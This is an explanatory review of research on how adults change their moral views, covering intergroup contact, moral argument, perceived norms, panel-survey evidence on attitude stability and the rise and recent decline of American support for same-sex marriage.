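# How adults change their moral views: evidence on contact between groups, argument and social norms

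## What counts as a change of moral view, and how it is measured

A moral attitude is a person's own judgment that something is right, wrong, permissible or owed to someone. Adults do revise these judgments, sometimes in large numbers. In the United States, support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then fell to 65% by May 2026, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026). Psychologists, political scientists and economists have proposed three main causes: personal contact with members of other groups, moral argument, and changes in what people believe others approve of. The effects measured in experiments are usually small. Testing these causes is difficult partly because "changing one's mind" on a moral question can mean several things.

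### Four things that can change

David Blankenhorn, the founder of the Institute for American Values, wrote a book against same-sex marriage in 2007. In 2010 he was the star witness in federal court for the defenders of Proposition 8, California's ban on same-sex marriage. *A Leading Gay Marriage Foe Reconsiders*, by Harrison and Shafer, reports that two years later he announced in the *New York Times* that he would stop fighting same-sex marriage.

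David Blankenhorn's moral attitude to same-sex marriage changed, by his own account. The New Civil Rights Movement (2014), a news site, quoted him calling legal recognition "a victory for basic fairness". The change was narrower than the headlines suggested, because he reached a new conclusion from roughly the same premises. He still believed that children have a right to be raised by the two parents who brought them into the world, the principle behind his earlier opposition. He had also already conceded under cross-examination in 2010 that legalisation would probably be good for same-sex couples and their children.

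Blankenhorn's feelings towards gay people are a separate matter. Prejudice is a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to, and he may not have had much of it in the first place. *David Blankenhorn Changes His Mind About SSM* (2012), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, described his opposition to same-sex marriage as "never grounded in anti-gay attitudes". He did, however, later write of a "gradual breakthrough of empathy".

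A perceived norm is what a person believes, correctly or not, that most others do or approve of. Blankenhorn gave "respect for an emerging consensus" as one of his reasons in 2012. His behaviour also changed. After testifying for one state's ban, he helped to defeat a proposed ban in Minnesota, according to *Star Witness for Prop. 8 Says Why He Now Supports Marriage Equality*, a page from the American Foundation for Equal Rights, which campaigned for same-sex marriage.

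These four can change separately, and so can the answers to two questions that are both about what is right. Gallup asks Americans whether same-sex marriage should be legal and, separately, whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable. In 2022, 71% said yes to each. A year later, support for legal marriage was still 71%, but the share calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable had dropped to 64%. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) found that 28% of Americans said same-sex marriage conflicted with their religion but agreed that gay and straight couples should have equal legal rights. That group split almost evenly on whether to legalise same-sex marriage, 46% to 44%.

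The wording of a question also affects the result. Pew asked people whether they favoured or opposed "allowing gays and lesbians to marry legally", and 49% were in favour. A few days earlier, the *Washington Post* and ABC News had asked whether such marriages should be legal or illegal, and 58% said legal. Anyone who reports that a moral view has changed should therefore give the exact question.

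### Why so much of the evidence is about prejudice

Research on contact between groups mostly measures prejudice because the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed contact in 1954 as a remedy for prejudice, and later researchers have tested it as one. Reviewers also focus on prejudice. In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) gathered 418 experiments and defined prejudice as animus, or negative bias, towards social groups and their members. They left out studies that measured only policy preferences.

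A result from this literature can therefore show that people feel warmer towards immigrants or trust them more without showing that they think immigrants are owed anything more. In one Norwegian experiment, soldiers who shared rooms with ethnic-minority recruits came to think better of immigrants' work ethic, but did not change their views on whether immigrants should have lesser welfare rights than natives. Lowe (2025) describes the study in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, a review of contact experiments. People can also hold a restrictive view without obvious dislike. In Pew's 2013 survey, a third of those who opposed same-sex marriage still wanted same-sex couples to have the same legal rights as others.

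Prejudice is still relevant to moral views, because dislike may help sustain a moral attitude. If it does, removing the dislike should weaken the attitude. But a fall in prejudice is indirect evidence of moral change, and it is stronger evidence when more of the moral view rested on dislike.

### Three proposed causes

The contact explanation is that getting to know members of an outgroup (a group one does not belong to) changes how one feels about them, and then what one thinks they are owed. Blankenhorn explained his own change of view this way in 2013. He had been debating the writer Jonathan Rauch in public, and at some point they stopped debating and began to talk about their lives and marriages.

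Those who stress argument think people change their views when they meet a reason they cannot answer, or notice that a principle they already hold has a consequence they had missed. In his 2012 article, for example, Blankenhorn wrote that if fighting gay marriage were going to help marriage overall, some sign of it should have appeared by then.

On the third account, people base their views on what they believe others do and approve of, and revise those views, or at least the ones they express publicly, when that belief changes. Tankard and Paluck point out in *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* that people's impressions of typical behaviour rarely match what those around them do. A perceived norm can therefore change even when the behaviour does not.

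Pew asked the 14% of the public who said they had come round to supporting same-sex marriage why they had changed their minds. About a third (32%) said they knew someone who was gay. A quarter said they had thought about it more or had simply grown older, and 18% said the world had changed and the shift was inevitable. Another 18% said people should be free to choose what makes them happy. All three causes appear in these answers. But people gave these reasons afterwards, and Blankenhorn's case shows why that is a problem. In 2012 he wrote about fairness, consensus and the failure of his own campaign to help marriage. In 2013 he wrote that he had changed "because of personal relationships", and that new studies or facts had nothing to do with it. Both accounts may be true, or he may not have known why he changed his mind.

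### Does reasoning change moral judgments?

Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that people are generally poor at identifying what causes their moral judgments. In his social intuitionist model, a judgment starts with a moral intuition, an evaluation that appears suddenly, without awareness of any steps leading to it. Slow, deliberate, conscious reasoning normally comes afterwards. When asked for a justification, the person acts more like a lawyer than a judge, searching for arguments that support the judgment already made.

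In Haidt's model, other people can change your moral view in two ways. Their arguments can trigger a new intuition in you, which he thought was how arguments persuade, rather than through logical force. Knowing that your friends condemn something can also influence you without any argument. You can also change your view on your own. You may reason your way to a conclusion that goes against your intuition, though Haidt thought this was rare and happened mainly when the intuition was weak. Or you may imagine yourself in someone else's position and find that you have a competing intuition.

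Haidt's best-known evidence comes from people's responses to a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong. They then cite dangers that the story rules out, and many end up saying they can't explain why it is wrong but know that it is. In a study of Americans and Brazilians, Haidt and two co-authors used other offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. People's expected discomfort at watching an act predicted their condemnation better than their beliefs about harm did.

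These cases are unusual, though. Haidt and his co-authors wrote the stories so that the ordinary reasons would not apply, so it is not surprising that people run out of reasons. People on every side of debates about marriage law or immigration have plenty of reasons. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact, and he insisted that it describes how people judge, without settling how they should.

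Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, accepted that intuitions are fast and automatic but argued that a person's earlier reasoning can shape them. Reasoning can change how people interpret a situation, as when someone angry at a student for missing an exam becomes sympathetic after learning of a death in the student's family. People can also choose what to expose themselves to. Students who chose to take a course on racism from a Black professor showed less automatic bias against Black people afterwards. Pizarro and Bloom added that ordinary people take moral stands against their own communities, such as the gentiles who rescued Jews in Nazi Germany or children who become vegetarian in meat-eating families. Such cases would be hard to explain if people mostly absorbed their views from those around them.

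The examples are good, but they do not show how common such reasoning is. The students had chosen to take the course, and a child may give up meat as easily out of disgust as because of an argument. Pizarro and Bloom argued that even if deliberation is rare, a single episode can set a person's automatic response to an issue for years.

Both sides now accept that argument can change a moral judgment, but they disagree about how often it does and by what route. Experiments can test how often fairly directly, as in the classroom studies that gave students arguments about eating meat. The route is harder to test, because if students change their minds after reading an argument, Haidt can reply that it triggered a feeling. His model does make a prediction that is easier to disprove: argument will do little between people who start with strong, opposed intuitions and may drive them further apart,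 while people with weak intuitions will tend to converge.

### What to look for in a study

People who have gay friends are more likely to support same-sex marriage, but the friendships may not be the cause. Accepting people may make gay friends more easily, or be more likely to learn that a friend is gay. Researchers address this with random assignment, using something like a coin flip to decide who gets the conversation, the argument or the place on a mixed football team, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. The comparison becomes less reliable if many people drop out before the final survey, especially if more leave one group than the other. Paluck and colleagues encountered this problem repeatedly.

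Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure the spread of answers. For a yes/no question, the SD is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share who say yes, so it is 0.5 when support is 50%. An effect of 0.08 SD, Lowe's average for preregistered experiments that isolate contact from other ingredients, would then raise support from 50% to 54% (0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04). An effect of 0.1 SD would raise it to about 55%, or 54% under another common conversion method. If 90% already agree, the SD is only 0.3, and the same 0.1 SD effect is a change of only three percentage points.

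A change of four points is less than half the gap between the results from the two poll wordings of March 2013. It is also a net figure, so four people in a hundred may have changed sides, or ten may have moved one way and six the other.

Published averages tend to be too high because studies with striking results are published more often than studies without them, a problem called publication bias. Suppose that twenty teams test a method that does nothing. On average, one of them will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by luck. If only that team publishes, readers will conclude that the method works. Small studies need a large estimate to pass the test, so a literature in which the smallest studies report the biggest effects is suspect. Paluck and colleagues found this pattern.

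The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypotheses and main outcomes before they analyse the results. They can then no longer present whichever outcome came out best as the main result, and reviewers can look for registered studies that were never published. Lowe cites an earlier review of 44 papers on contact in which the average effect was 0.22 SD, but about 0.13 SD in the 13 preregistered studies. Preregistered studies may differ in other ways too, so bias may not explain the whole gap.

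Preregistration does not stop participants from guessing what the researcher hopes to find and answering accordingly. Researchers can check for this by observing behaviour or putting real money at stake. Lowe compared outcomes within the same experiments and found effects almost 0.1 SD smaller on these measures than on plain survey answers, a large difference given that the average effect is about that size. But a wish to please the researcher cannot explain all the results. Paluck and colleagues cite several field experiments in which people's behaviour towards an outgroup changed but their stated attitudes did not.

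### How long, how far, and in which direction

Two further questions apply to every result in this field: how long a change lasts after its cause has ended (durability), and whether it extends beyond the situation that produced it (generalisation), for example from the group members a participant met to the whole group. Of the 418 experiments that Paluck and colleagues reviewed, 76% tested brief, cheap treatments whose long-term effect remains unclear.

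A change can last without carrying over to other settings. *Intergroup Contact Theory*, by Müller, Ninković and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the political scientist Salma Mousa added Muslim players to some Christian football teams in northern Iraq after the defeat of ISIS. Six months later, many of the Christians on mixed teams were still training with Muslim former teammates, but as a group they were no more likely than other Christian players to visit a restaurant in a nearby mainly Muslim city. A change in moral attitude on one issue also may or may not carry over to related issues. In Gallup's 2026 poll, 62% of Americans called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, and 38% said so of changing one's gender.

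Most of the experiments also try to change views in the same direction. Paluck and colleagues included only studies that tried to reduce prejudice, and much of this work aims at warmer views of immigrants, ethnic minorities or transgender people, which in American terms is a liberal shift. (Experiments on hostility between political parties are an exception.) This limits what the experiments can show about persuasion in general. A method that works when the surrounding culture is moving the same way might do much less when the culture is moving the other way, and a method that makes people more accepting may or may not have a counterpart that makes them more restrictive. Few researchers have tested these possibilities.

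Opinion has moved in both directions. The share of Republicans who favour legal same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Gallup, which had recorded the earlier rise with the same question. Both the rise and the fall are moral change in the sense used here. People can accept these figures and still disagree about whether either change was progress, which is a moral question.

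## How stable adults' moral views are: surveys that re-interview the same people

Gallup questions a new sample of Americans each time, so its figures cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. Support for same-sex marriage could have risen even if nobody changed their mind, as older opponents died and younger supporters reached adulthood (cohort replacement). To measure how individuals change over time (within-person change), researchers need a panel survey, which asks the same people the same questions at intervals.

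Even in a panel, people may change their answers without changing their views. They may have misread the question, or had no real opinion and made one up on the spot. With only two interviews, researchers cannot tell this noise from a real change. A third interview helps, because someone who has really changed their view should give the new answer again.

### Two models of a changing answer

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this idea to test two models. In the active updating model, people revise a view when they encounter something new and keep the revised view until something else changes it. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline, and their answers vary around it. Which model is right matters for explaining how a whole society changes. Vaisey's (2023) lecture slides, *Cohorts and Cultural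 Change*, link active updating to individual responses to the "zeitgeist" and settled dispositions to demographic replacement.

The test uses each person's answers at three interviews, *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃, and predicts the third from the first two:

E(*y*₃) = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

β measures consistency, or how well the two earlier answers together predict the third. It is close to 0 if people answer almost at random. φ divides the predictive weight between the two earlier answers. If people update and keep their new views, the second answer is the better guide and φ moves towards 1. If they wobble around a baseline, the two earlier answers are equally good guides and φ is 0.5. The constant α absorbs any shift that everyone makes together.

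Suppose a woman rates her agreement with same-sex marriage at 2 out of 5 in 2006 and at 4 in 2008. With β = 1 and α = 0 for simplicity, pure updating (φ = 1) predicts that she will answer 4 in 2010, because she has changed her mind and 4 is now her view. Settled dispositions (φ = 0.5) predict 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, because both answers are equally good evidence of her baseline. An answer of 4 in 2010 would fit the updating model better, and an answer of 2 would fit the settled model better. But one person's answers can't show which model is right, since someone with a baseline of 3 will sometimes answer 2, 4 and 4 by chance. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated φ from everyone who had answered a question three times.

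For a yes/no question, the same logic applies to the share of switchers who keep their new answer. Suppose a person with a settled view says yes with a fixed probability *p* at each of three interviews. The chance that she switches at the second interview and then sticks (no-yes-yes or yes-no-no) is *p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *p*)², which equals *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that she switches and then switches back is the same. So if nobody really changes, half of those who switch at the second interview should keep the new answer at the third, and a share above half is a sign of lasting change.

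Kiley and Vaisey use the example of a question about whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. By chance alone, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again at the third interview, and 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, showed lasting change. This is probably a little low. If everyone who really changed kept the new answer, and half of the other switchers kept it by luck, then 37 people really changed (37 + 220/2 = 147), or 1.6% of the sample. By either estimate, the great majority of the 257 had not changed their minds for good.

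### What the American panels show

The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It started panels of about 2,000 people in 2006, 2008 and 2010 and interviewed each panel again after two and four years. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items and found no evidence of updating on 75, about 40%. Most of the φ estimates were between 0.5 and 0.6. By their method of counting, lasting change involved less than 1% of the sample on most items and no more than 5% on any. These figures are small even when doubled, as in the abortion example.

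Many of the most stable items concern morality. More than half of the items on gender, family, race, sex and civil liberties showed no updating. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government showed the most, with φ reaching 0.95 in the panel where the presidency changed hands between the first two interviews. Those respondents were judging a different administration, so they could change their answers without changing their standards.

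Gay rights were the clearest exception among moral issues. All six items showed updating, and the question on same-sex marriage had one of the highest values. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that unusually intense public attention, together with a shift among political elites, led more people than usual to reconsider. Public opinion on legalising marijuana had also changed a great deal, but they found only weak updating there and infer that cohort replacement accounted for most of the change. Public attention cannot be the whole explanation, because some views on abortion and premarital sex also showed updating without a comparable national debate during those years.

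Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a different statistical method. They analysed each panel separately and fitted the models to all three answers instead of only predicting the last one. Across 536 combinations of item and panel, the results favoured settled dispositions in 71% and updating in 16%, and were inconclusive in the rest. Only three items showed updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Having a gun at home is a good check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so changes in this answer should last. But Vaisey and Kiley used the same interviews as the earlier analysis, so their results help rule out a faulty method but not the effects of an unusual period or country.

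The preprint *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* covers 610 items from seven surveys in five countries. It reports that within-person change is common but accounts for only a small share of the variation left after removing noise. Another version of the paper adds that such change is less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree.

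### Steady ranks and a moving average

Attitudes to homosexuality look much more stable in another study of the same panels, Ekstam's *Change and Continuity in Attitudes Toward Homosexuality Across the Lifespan*. The correlation between people's answers four years apart was 0.70 on whether same-sex couples should have the right to marry and 0.72 on whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. By comparison, it was 0.59 for describing oneself as liberal or conservative and 0.80 for party identification.

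These correlations barely depended on the time between interviews. On the marriage question, the correlation was 0.72 over two years and 0.70 over four. If each answer depended only on the one before, as in the simplest version of updating, the four-year correlation would have been about 0.52 (0.72 × 0.72).

A correlation, however, measures whether people keep their places relative to one another, so it would not change if everybody's score rose by the same amount. Average support for same-sex marriage in the panels rose by about 0.07 in four years, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cohort replacement cannot explain this rise, because these were the same people, although selective dropout may have contributed to it. The rise equals about 0.18 SD, more than twice the average effect that Lowe found in preregistered contact experiments.

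Kiley and Vaisey point out that their φ cannot detect a shift of this kind either, because α absorbs it. Their results therefore do not rule out large changes of opinion among living adults. They found little lasting change in which some people move and others do not. Ekstam notes that earlier panel studies of the subject, including one by Lee and Mutz, mostly examined the direction of change.

### The same dilemma a week later

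Some of the noise in panel surveys might come from the long gaps between interviews. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, waited only six to eight days before asking people again. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which a character could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants rated whether the character should do it on a seven-point scale, then in the second session rated the same dilemmas with the characters' names changed.

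About half of the ratings (49%) were different the second time. An average of 14% had crossed the midpoint, meaning that the participant now favoured an act they had opposed or the reverse, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. The average reversal covered 3.56 points. Slightly more than half of the participants reversed themselves on at least one of the six dilemmas.

To check whether these people had changed their minds after thinking it over, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 participants back for a third round. A considered change of mind ought to last, but those who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse again than those who had not (the odds were about five times as high). Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind on any, and these people accounted for about a fifth of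 the reversals. Nobody in the study was given a new argument, so the result shows that judgments change a good deal without one, but it is little evidence about whether arguments work.

Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to dilemmas of this kind were about as stable as answers to the general moral statements in two standard questionnaires, even though the dilemmas are meant to be hard. The results were similar on three different measures of stability.

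This is a serious problem for any study that measures attitudes once before and once after an event. A researcher who showed people a film between the first two rounds could truthfully report that 14% of judgments had switched sides, even if the film did nothing. The problem is worse when participants are chosen for their strong views. The average correlation between the first two rounds was 0.66, so people who start one SD above the average on a dilemma will tend to be only 0.66 SD above it a week later, even without any treatment. That apparent softening of 0.34 SD is about four times Lowe's preregistered average for contact.

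Random assignment solves most of this, because answers in the comparison group fluctuate just as much, so the difference between the two averages is still a fair estimate of the effect. Noise still makes small effects harder to detect. A single follow-up shows only that the groups differ on that day, so experimenters need further follow-ups to learn whether an effect lasts. Panel studies of intergroup contact are harder to interpret, because friendships are not randomly assigned and noise in the answers can hide or distort the effects of friendship.

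### Do views form early and then hold?

According to the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are especially open to influence between about 18 and 30, and they keep the views they settle on in those years for the rest of their lives. One rival hypothesis is that views become more stable with every decade of life. Another is that openness returns in old age, perhaps because retirement and other changes of role unsettle people.

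Ekstam's results best fit the idea that views harden steadily with age. The estimated link between people's first and last answers on whether same-sex relations are wrong rose in a roughly straight line from 0.63 at age 18 to 0.82 at age 80, without levelling off at 30. The pattern was not statistically significant in the earliest of the three panels. Four years of interviews also cannot fully separate the effect of being 70 from the effect of having grown up in the 1940s. Ekstam thinks the second explanation is unlikely because public opinion had moved against the views common among older people, which should have made their answers less steady.

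Kiley and Vaisey found consistent age differences in only 22 of the 108 items that showed some updating. On most of these, younger people updated more. On a few, including political ideology and whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, updating disappeared after 30, as the hypothesis predicts. But on eight items older people updated more. One was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which few people have to decide at 20. On the 75 items that showed no updating, even the youngest adults seemed settled, which suggests that many views form before 18, the survey's minimum age. The evidence that views stay stable in adulthood is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for a special window between 18 and 30.

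In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested whether adults' views are stable only because their circumstances are. He cites the sociologist Lersch's 2023 work for the view that new roles and relationships in adulthood continue to inform people's outlook. Using panels from Germany, Switzerland and Britain lasting 11 to 36 years, he compared people before and after six events, such as marriage, a first child, unemployment and retirement, with similar people who had not gone through them. Across 40 political attitudes, the median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A first job was a partial exception, with shifts of 0.08 to 0.10 on some questions about immigration.

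Yet the same data contained plenty of individual movement. About a third of the trajectories had changes above 0.25, and nearly a tenth were above 0.50. Some of this is noise, since Keskintürk counted movement in either direction, so random fluctuations add to the total instead of cancelling out. Some may also be real change that cancels out in the averages, if parenthood makes one person more conservative and another less so. His results are stronger evidence against life events pushing everyone the same way than against life events affecting individuals.

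### What panels miss

Rare conversions are almost impossible to find with these methods. If one person in 200 changed their mind for good, a panel of 1,300 would contain six or seven of them, among perhaps hundreds whose answers had fluctuated without lasting change. The surveys would also miss anyone who changed their mind and then changed it back between two interviews. About 36% of those who began the General Social Survey panels had dropped out by the third interview, and if people going through upheavals are harder to reach, the panels will understate change.

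The timing of a change also affects whether a panel survey can show that it lasted. If a panel survey had asked David Blankenhorn about same-sex marriage in 2008, 2010 and 2012, he would have given the same answer twice and then a new one. Such a case adds almost nothing to Kiley and Vaisey's original test, because only a fourth interview could show whether the new answer lasted.

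## Same-sex marriage in American opinion polls: the rise since 1988 and the decline since 2022

Most adults' moral views look settled when researchers re-interview the same people, yet American opinion on same-sex marriage has changed enormously. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared 483 attitude questions that the General Social Survey had asked at least three times over ten years or more. The median question moved by 5.4 percentage points between its first and last appearance. Agreement that homosexual couples should have the right to marry rose by 47.6 points, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, more than any other item. (The ranking depends partly on how one treats people with no view either way. Rosenfeld counted them as not agreeing, and leaving them out would put several other questions ahead, including some on interracial marriage.)

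Gallup's polls show a similar rise. Support was 42% in 2004, reached a majority for the first time in 2011 and was 61% in 2016, according to Gallup's *Record Party Divide 10 Years After Same-Sex Marriage Ruling* (2025). It peaked at 71% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69%, 68% and, in May 2026, 65%.

### Changed minds or new generations?

These polls record when each respondent was born. In 1989 the sociologist Glen Firebaugh published a way of using this to estimate how much of a trend comes from cohort replacement. The first step is to fit a regression to all the interviews:

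*y* = *a* + *b*₁ × (survey year) + *b*₂ × (birth year)

Here *y* is 1 if a person holds the view in question and 0 if not. The slope *b*₁ is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and *b*₂ is the difference, within any one survey, between people born a year apart. The change from the first survey to the last is then roughly

change ≈ *b*₁(*T*₂ − *T*₁) + *b*₂(*C*₂ − *C*₁)

where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the years of the two surveys and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the average birth years of their respondents. The first term is change within cohorts, which researchers usually read as people changing their minds. The second is cohort replacement.

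Dawn Baunach, another sociologist, applied the method to the General Social Survey's marriage question in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (2011). Opposition fell from 71% in 1988 to 52% in 2006, and about two-thirds of the fall came from people changing their minds. The surveys were 18 years apart. The average birth year probably moved by a little less, about 16.5 years, because the population was ageing. Slopes of −0.7 points per survey year and −0.38 points per birth year would give her result:

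(−0.7 × 18) + (−0.38 × 16.5) = −12.6 − 6.3 = −18.9 points

These slopes are calculated back from the rounded percentages, so Baunach's own estimates may differ slightly. On these figures, people born in 1940 became about 13 points less likely to oppose same-sex marriage over the period. In any given year, people born in 1960 were about 8 points less likely to oppose it than people born in 1940.

Pew Research Center's figures allow a cruder check. Support in its polls rose from 33% in 2003 to 49% in 2013, while Millennials, born since 1980, grew from 9% to 27% of adults. Pew attributed much of the rise to Millennials reaching adulthood. But support also rose within each group, from 51% to 70% among Millennials and from about 31% to 41% among everyone older. If support within each group had stayed at its 2003 level, the Millennials' growing share would have added only about 4 of the 16 points.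 This estimate somewhat understates the effect of generational replacement, because it treats everyone born before 1980 as one group and because most of the Millennials of 2013 were not yet adults in 2003.

The balance between the two processes has changed over time. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied Firebaugh's method to an older question, whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share answering "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The table gives their estimates in percentage points.

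| Period | Total change | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

(The two parts do not add up exactly to the total, because the regression fits straight lines through all the surveys in a period.)

Opinion barely moved before 1991 because two trends cancelled out. New adults were more accepting than the people they replaced, but people who were already adults became less accepting. After 1991, existing adults became more accepting too, and their changing views contributed much more to the rise than generational replacement did.

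Age is survey year minus birth year, so the regression cannot separate the effect of getting older from the effects of the times or of one's generation. It also measures only net change. Much of the difference between generations may reflect their members' education, religion and other characteristics. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for education, religious attendance, political views and similar characteristics, their estimate of the change due to cohort replacement over the whole period fell by 46%, while their estimate of change within cohorts hardly moved.

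These results are compatible with Kiley and Vaisey's, because the within-cohort figures mainly measure the kind of shared shift that their test leaves out.

### Why people changed their minds

*Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* (Lee and Mutz, 2018) used answers from the same 1,378 Americans to the same questions in 2008, 2014 and 2016, which is data most researchers on this subject lack. Respondents could support full marriage rights, civil unions only, or no legal recognition. Between one interview and the next, 16% to 29% changed their answer, mostly towards more support. Lee and Mutz used a fixed-effects model, which compares each person only with that same person at other times, so stable traits such as temperament or upbringing cannot create a false link between a possible cause and a person's opinion.

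Gaining a gay friend or relative, or learning that a current friend or relative was gay, raised the estimated probability of supporting full marriage rights by about 20 percentage points. Support also grew among people who went to religious services less often, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained educational qualifications.

These are large effects, but most people's circumstances did not change. The share with a gay friend or relative rose only from 64% to 71%, so contact can explain about 1.5 points (0.073 × 20) of the 13-point rise in support. All the factors together explain about 4 points, or 30% of the rise.

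Most of the rise therefore remains unexplained. It was similar across age groups, races, regions and levels of education, although Republicans moved more than Democrats, who had started out more supportive. Lee and Mutz found no sign that Barack Obama's support had moved Democrats or Black Americans, that Pope Francis had moved Catholics, or that legalisation in a state had moved its residents.

Even the 30% is uncertain, because acceptance may lead to contact as well as result from it. In a second model, Lee and Mutz allowed for influence in both directions, and contact still appeared to affect acceptance, but that model depends on its own assumptions. Moving to a big city could also bring new friends, less churchgoing and new opinions at once.

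Rosenfeld traced the start of the shift to the early 1990s, when the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" dropped from 77% in 1991 to 66% in 1993. Generations whose average ages were about 20, 40 and 60 all began to change their views at around the same time, which suggests a cause that reached the whole country. Rosenfeld proposed two possible causes. The first is that Bill Clinton promised during his 1992 presidential campaign to end the ban on gay people in the military, and spoke of them as part of a common American community. The second is that gay people were coming out in large numbers. In *Newsweek* polls, the share of Americans with a gay friend or acquaintance rose from 23% in 1985 to 67% in 2008.

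The evidence for Clinton's influence is mostly timing, which is imprecise because the General Social Survey did not ask the question in 1992. The drop may have begun before or after the campaign. As president, Clinton signed a law that blocked federal recognition of same-sex marriages, and acceptance kept rising.

Coming out is a better-supported explanation, since Lee and Mutz found that changes in individuals' contact with gay people were linked to changes in their support for same-sex marriage. But the share of Americans with a gay friend passed 50% around 1995, and support for same-sex marriage passed 50% only around 2012. Rosenfeld infers that contact changed people's views slowly. That may be right, though many other things could have raised support in those 17 years.

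### How far to trust the reasons people give

In a 2013 Pew survey, about a third of the people who had changed their minds in favor of same-sex marriage said it was because they knew someone gay. But 87% of Americans knew someone gay by then, according to a Pew figure that Lee and Mutz cite. Even if all of the 13% who didn't were among the 44% who opposed same-sex marriage, that leaves 31% of Americans, or seven in ten opponents, who knew someone gay and still opposed it. Knowing a gay person may still have mattered to the people who mentioned it, but it cannot have been enough on its own.

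To say what caused their views to change, people have to guess what they would think without that cause. They also often answer a question about change by stating their current opinion, as Graham and Coppock (2021) found in *Asking About Attitude Change*. In a 2017 poll in Alabama, 29% of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more likely to support him. Presumably most of them meant that they supported him anyway. Graham and Coppock got more accurate answers by asking people for their present view and then what it would have been without the information, though people sometimes guessed the second answer wrong.

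People also tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, so Pew's figure of 14% of adults who had changed their minds is probably too low. Opponents claimed even more consistency, as 44% of adults opposed same-sex marriage and 41% said they always had. The answers Pew collected are useful for learning which explanations seem natural to people who have changed their minds, but they are weak evidence of how much each cause contributed.

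### The decline since 2022

Most of the recent fall has been among Republicans. The table gives Gallup's figures for the share of each party that supports legal same-sex marriage. The 2004 figures are from Lotz (2026), *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*.

| | 2004 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 54% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Independents | 48% | 73% | 76% | 67% |
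| Republicans | 22% | 55% | 41% | 37% |
| All adults | 42% | 71% | 68% | 65% |

Support among independents fell nine points in the last year alone, but a single poll usually includes only a few hundred people from each party group, so some of this may be chance. Party figures can also shift because people change party. If supporters of same-sex marriage stopped calling themselves Republicans, support among Republicans would fall even if nobody changed their mind about the issue. That may explain part of the gap between the parties, but it cannot explain a fall in the national total.

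Gallup found a similar rise and fall in the share of Americans who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, then down to 62% by 2026. Among Republicans, the share fell 21 points between 2022 and 2026, to 35%.

Cohort replacement was probably still raising support for same-sex marriage between 2022 and 2026. At the rate Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated for 2002 to 2018, about half a point a year, it would have added two points. Overall support fell by six points, so support among people who were already adults in 2022 would have fallen by about eight. This figure is rough because the rate comes from a different question and an earlier period.

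Levels of support vary between polls. In July 2026, Christianity Daily's *Support for Same-Sex Marriage Falls to 54%, Down From 71% Peak* reported a survey in which 54% said same-sex marriage should be legal, 32% said it should not and 13% were not sure. The 54% and 71% in the headline come from different questions. Among those who gave an opinion, 63% were in favour (54 out of 86), close to Gallup's figure from two months earlier.

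### Evidence from 2.5 million volunteers

Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, report a reversal in prejudice too. They analysed 2.5 million responses that Americans gave on the Project Implicit website between 2021 and 2024, on seven subjects including sexuality. For the explicit measure, visitors say whether they prefer straight or gay people on a scale from −3 to +3, where 0 means no preference. The implicit measure is a timed test that compares how quickly they sort words and images when "gay" is paired with "good" and "straight" with "bad", and when the pairings are reversed.

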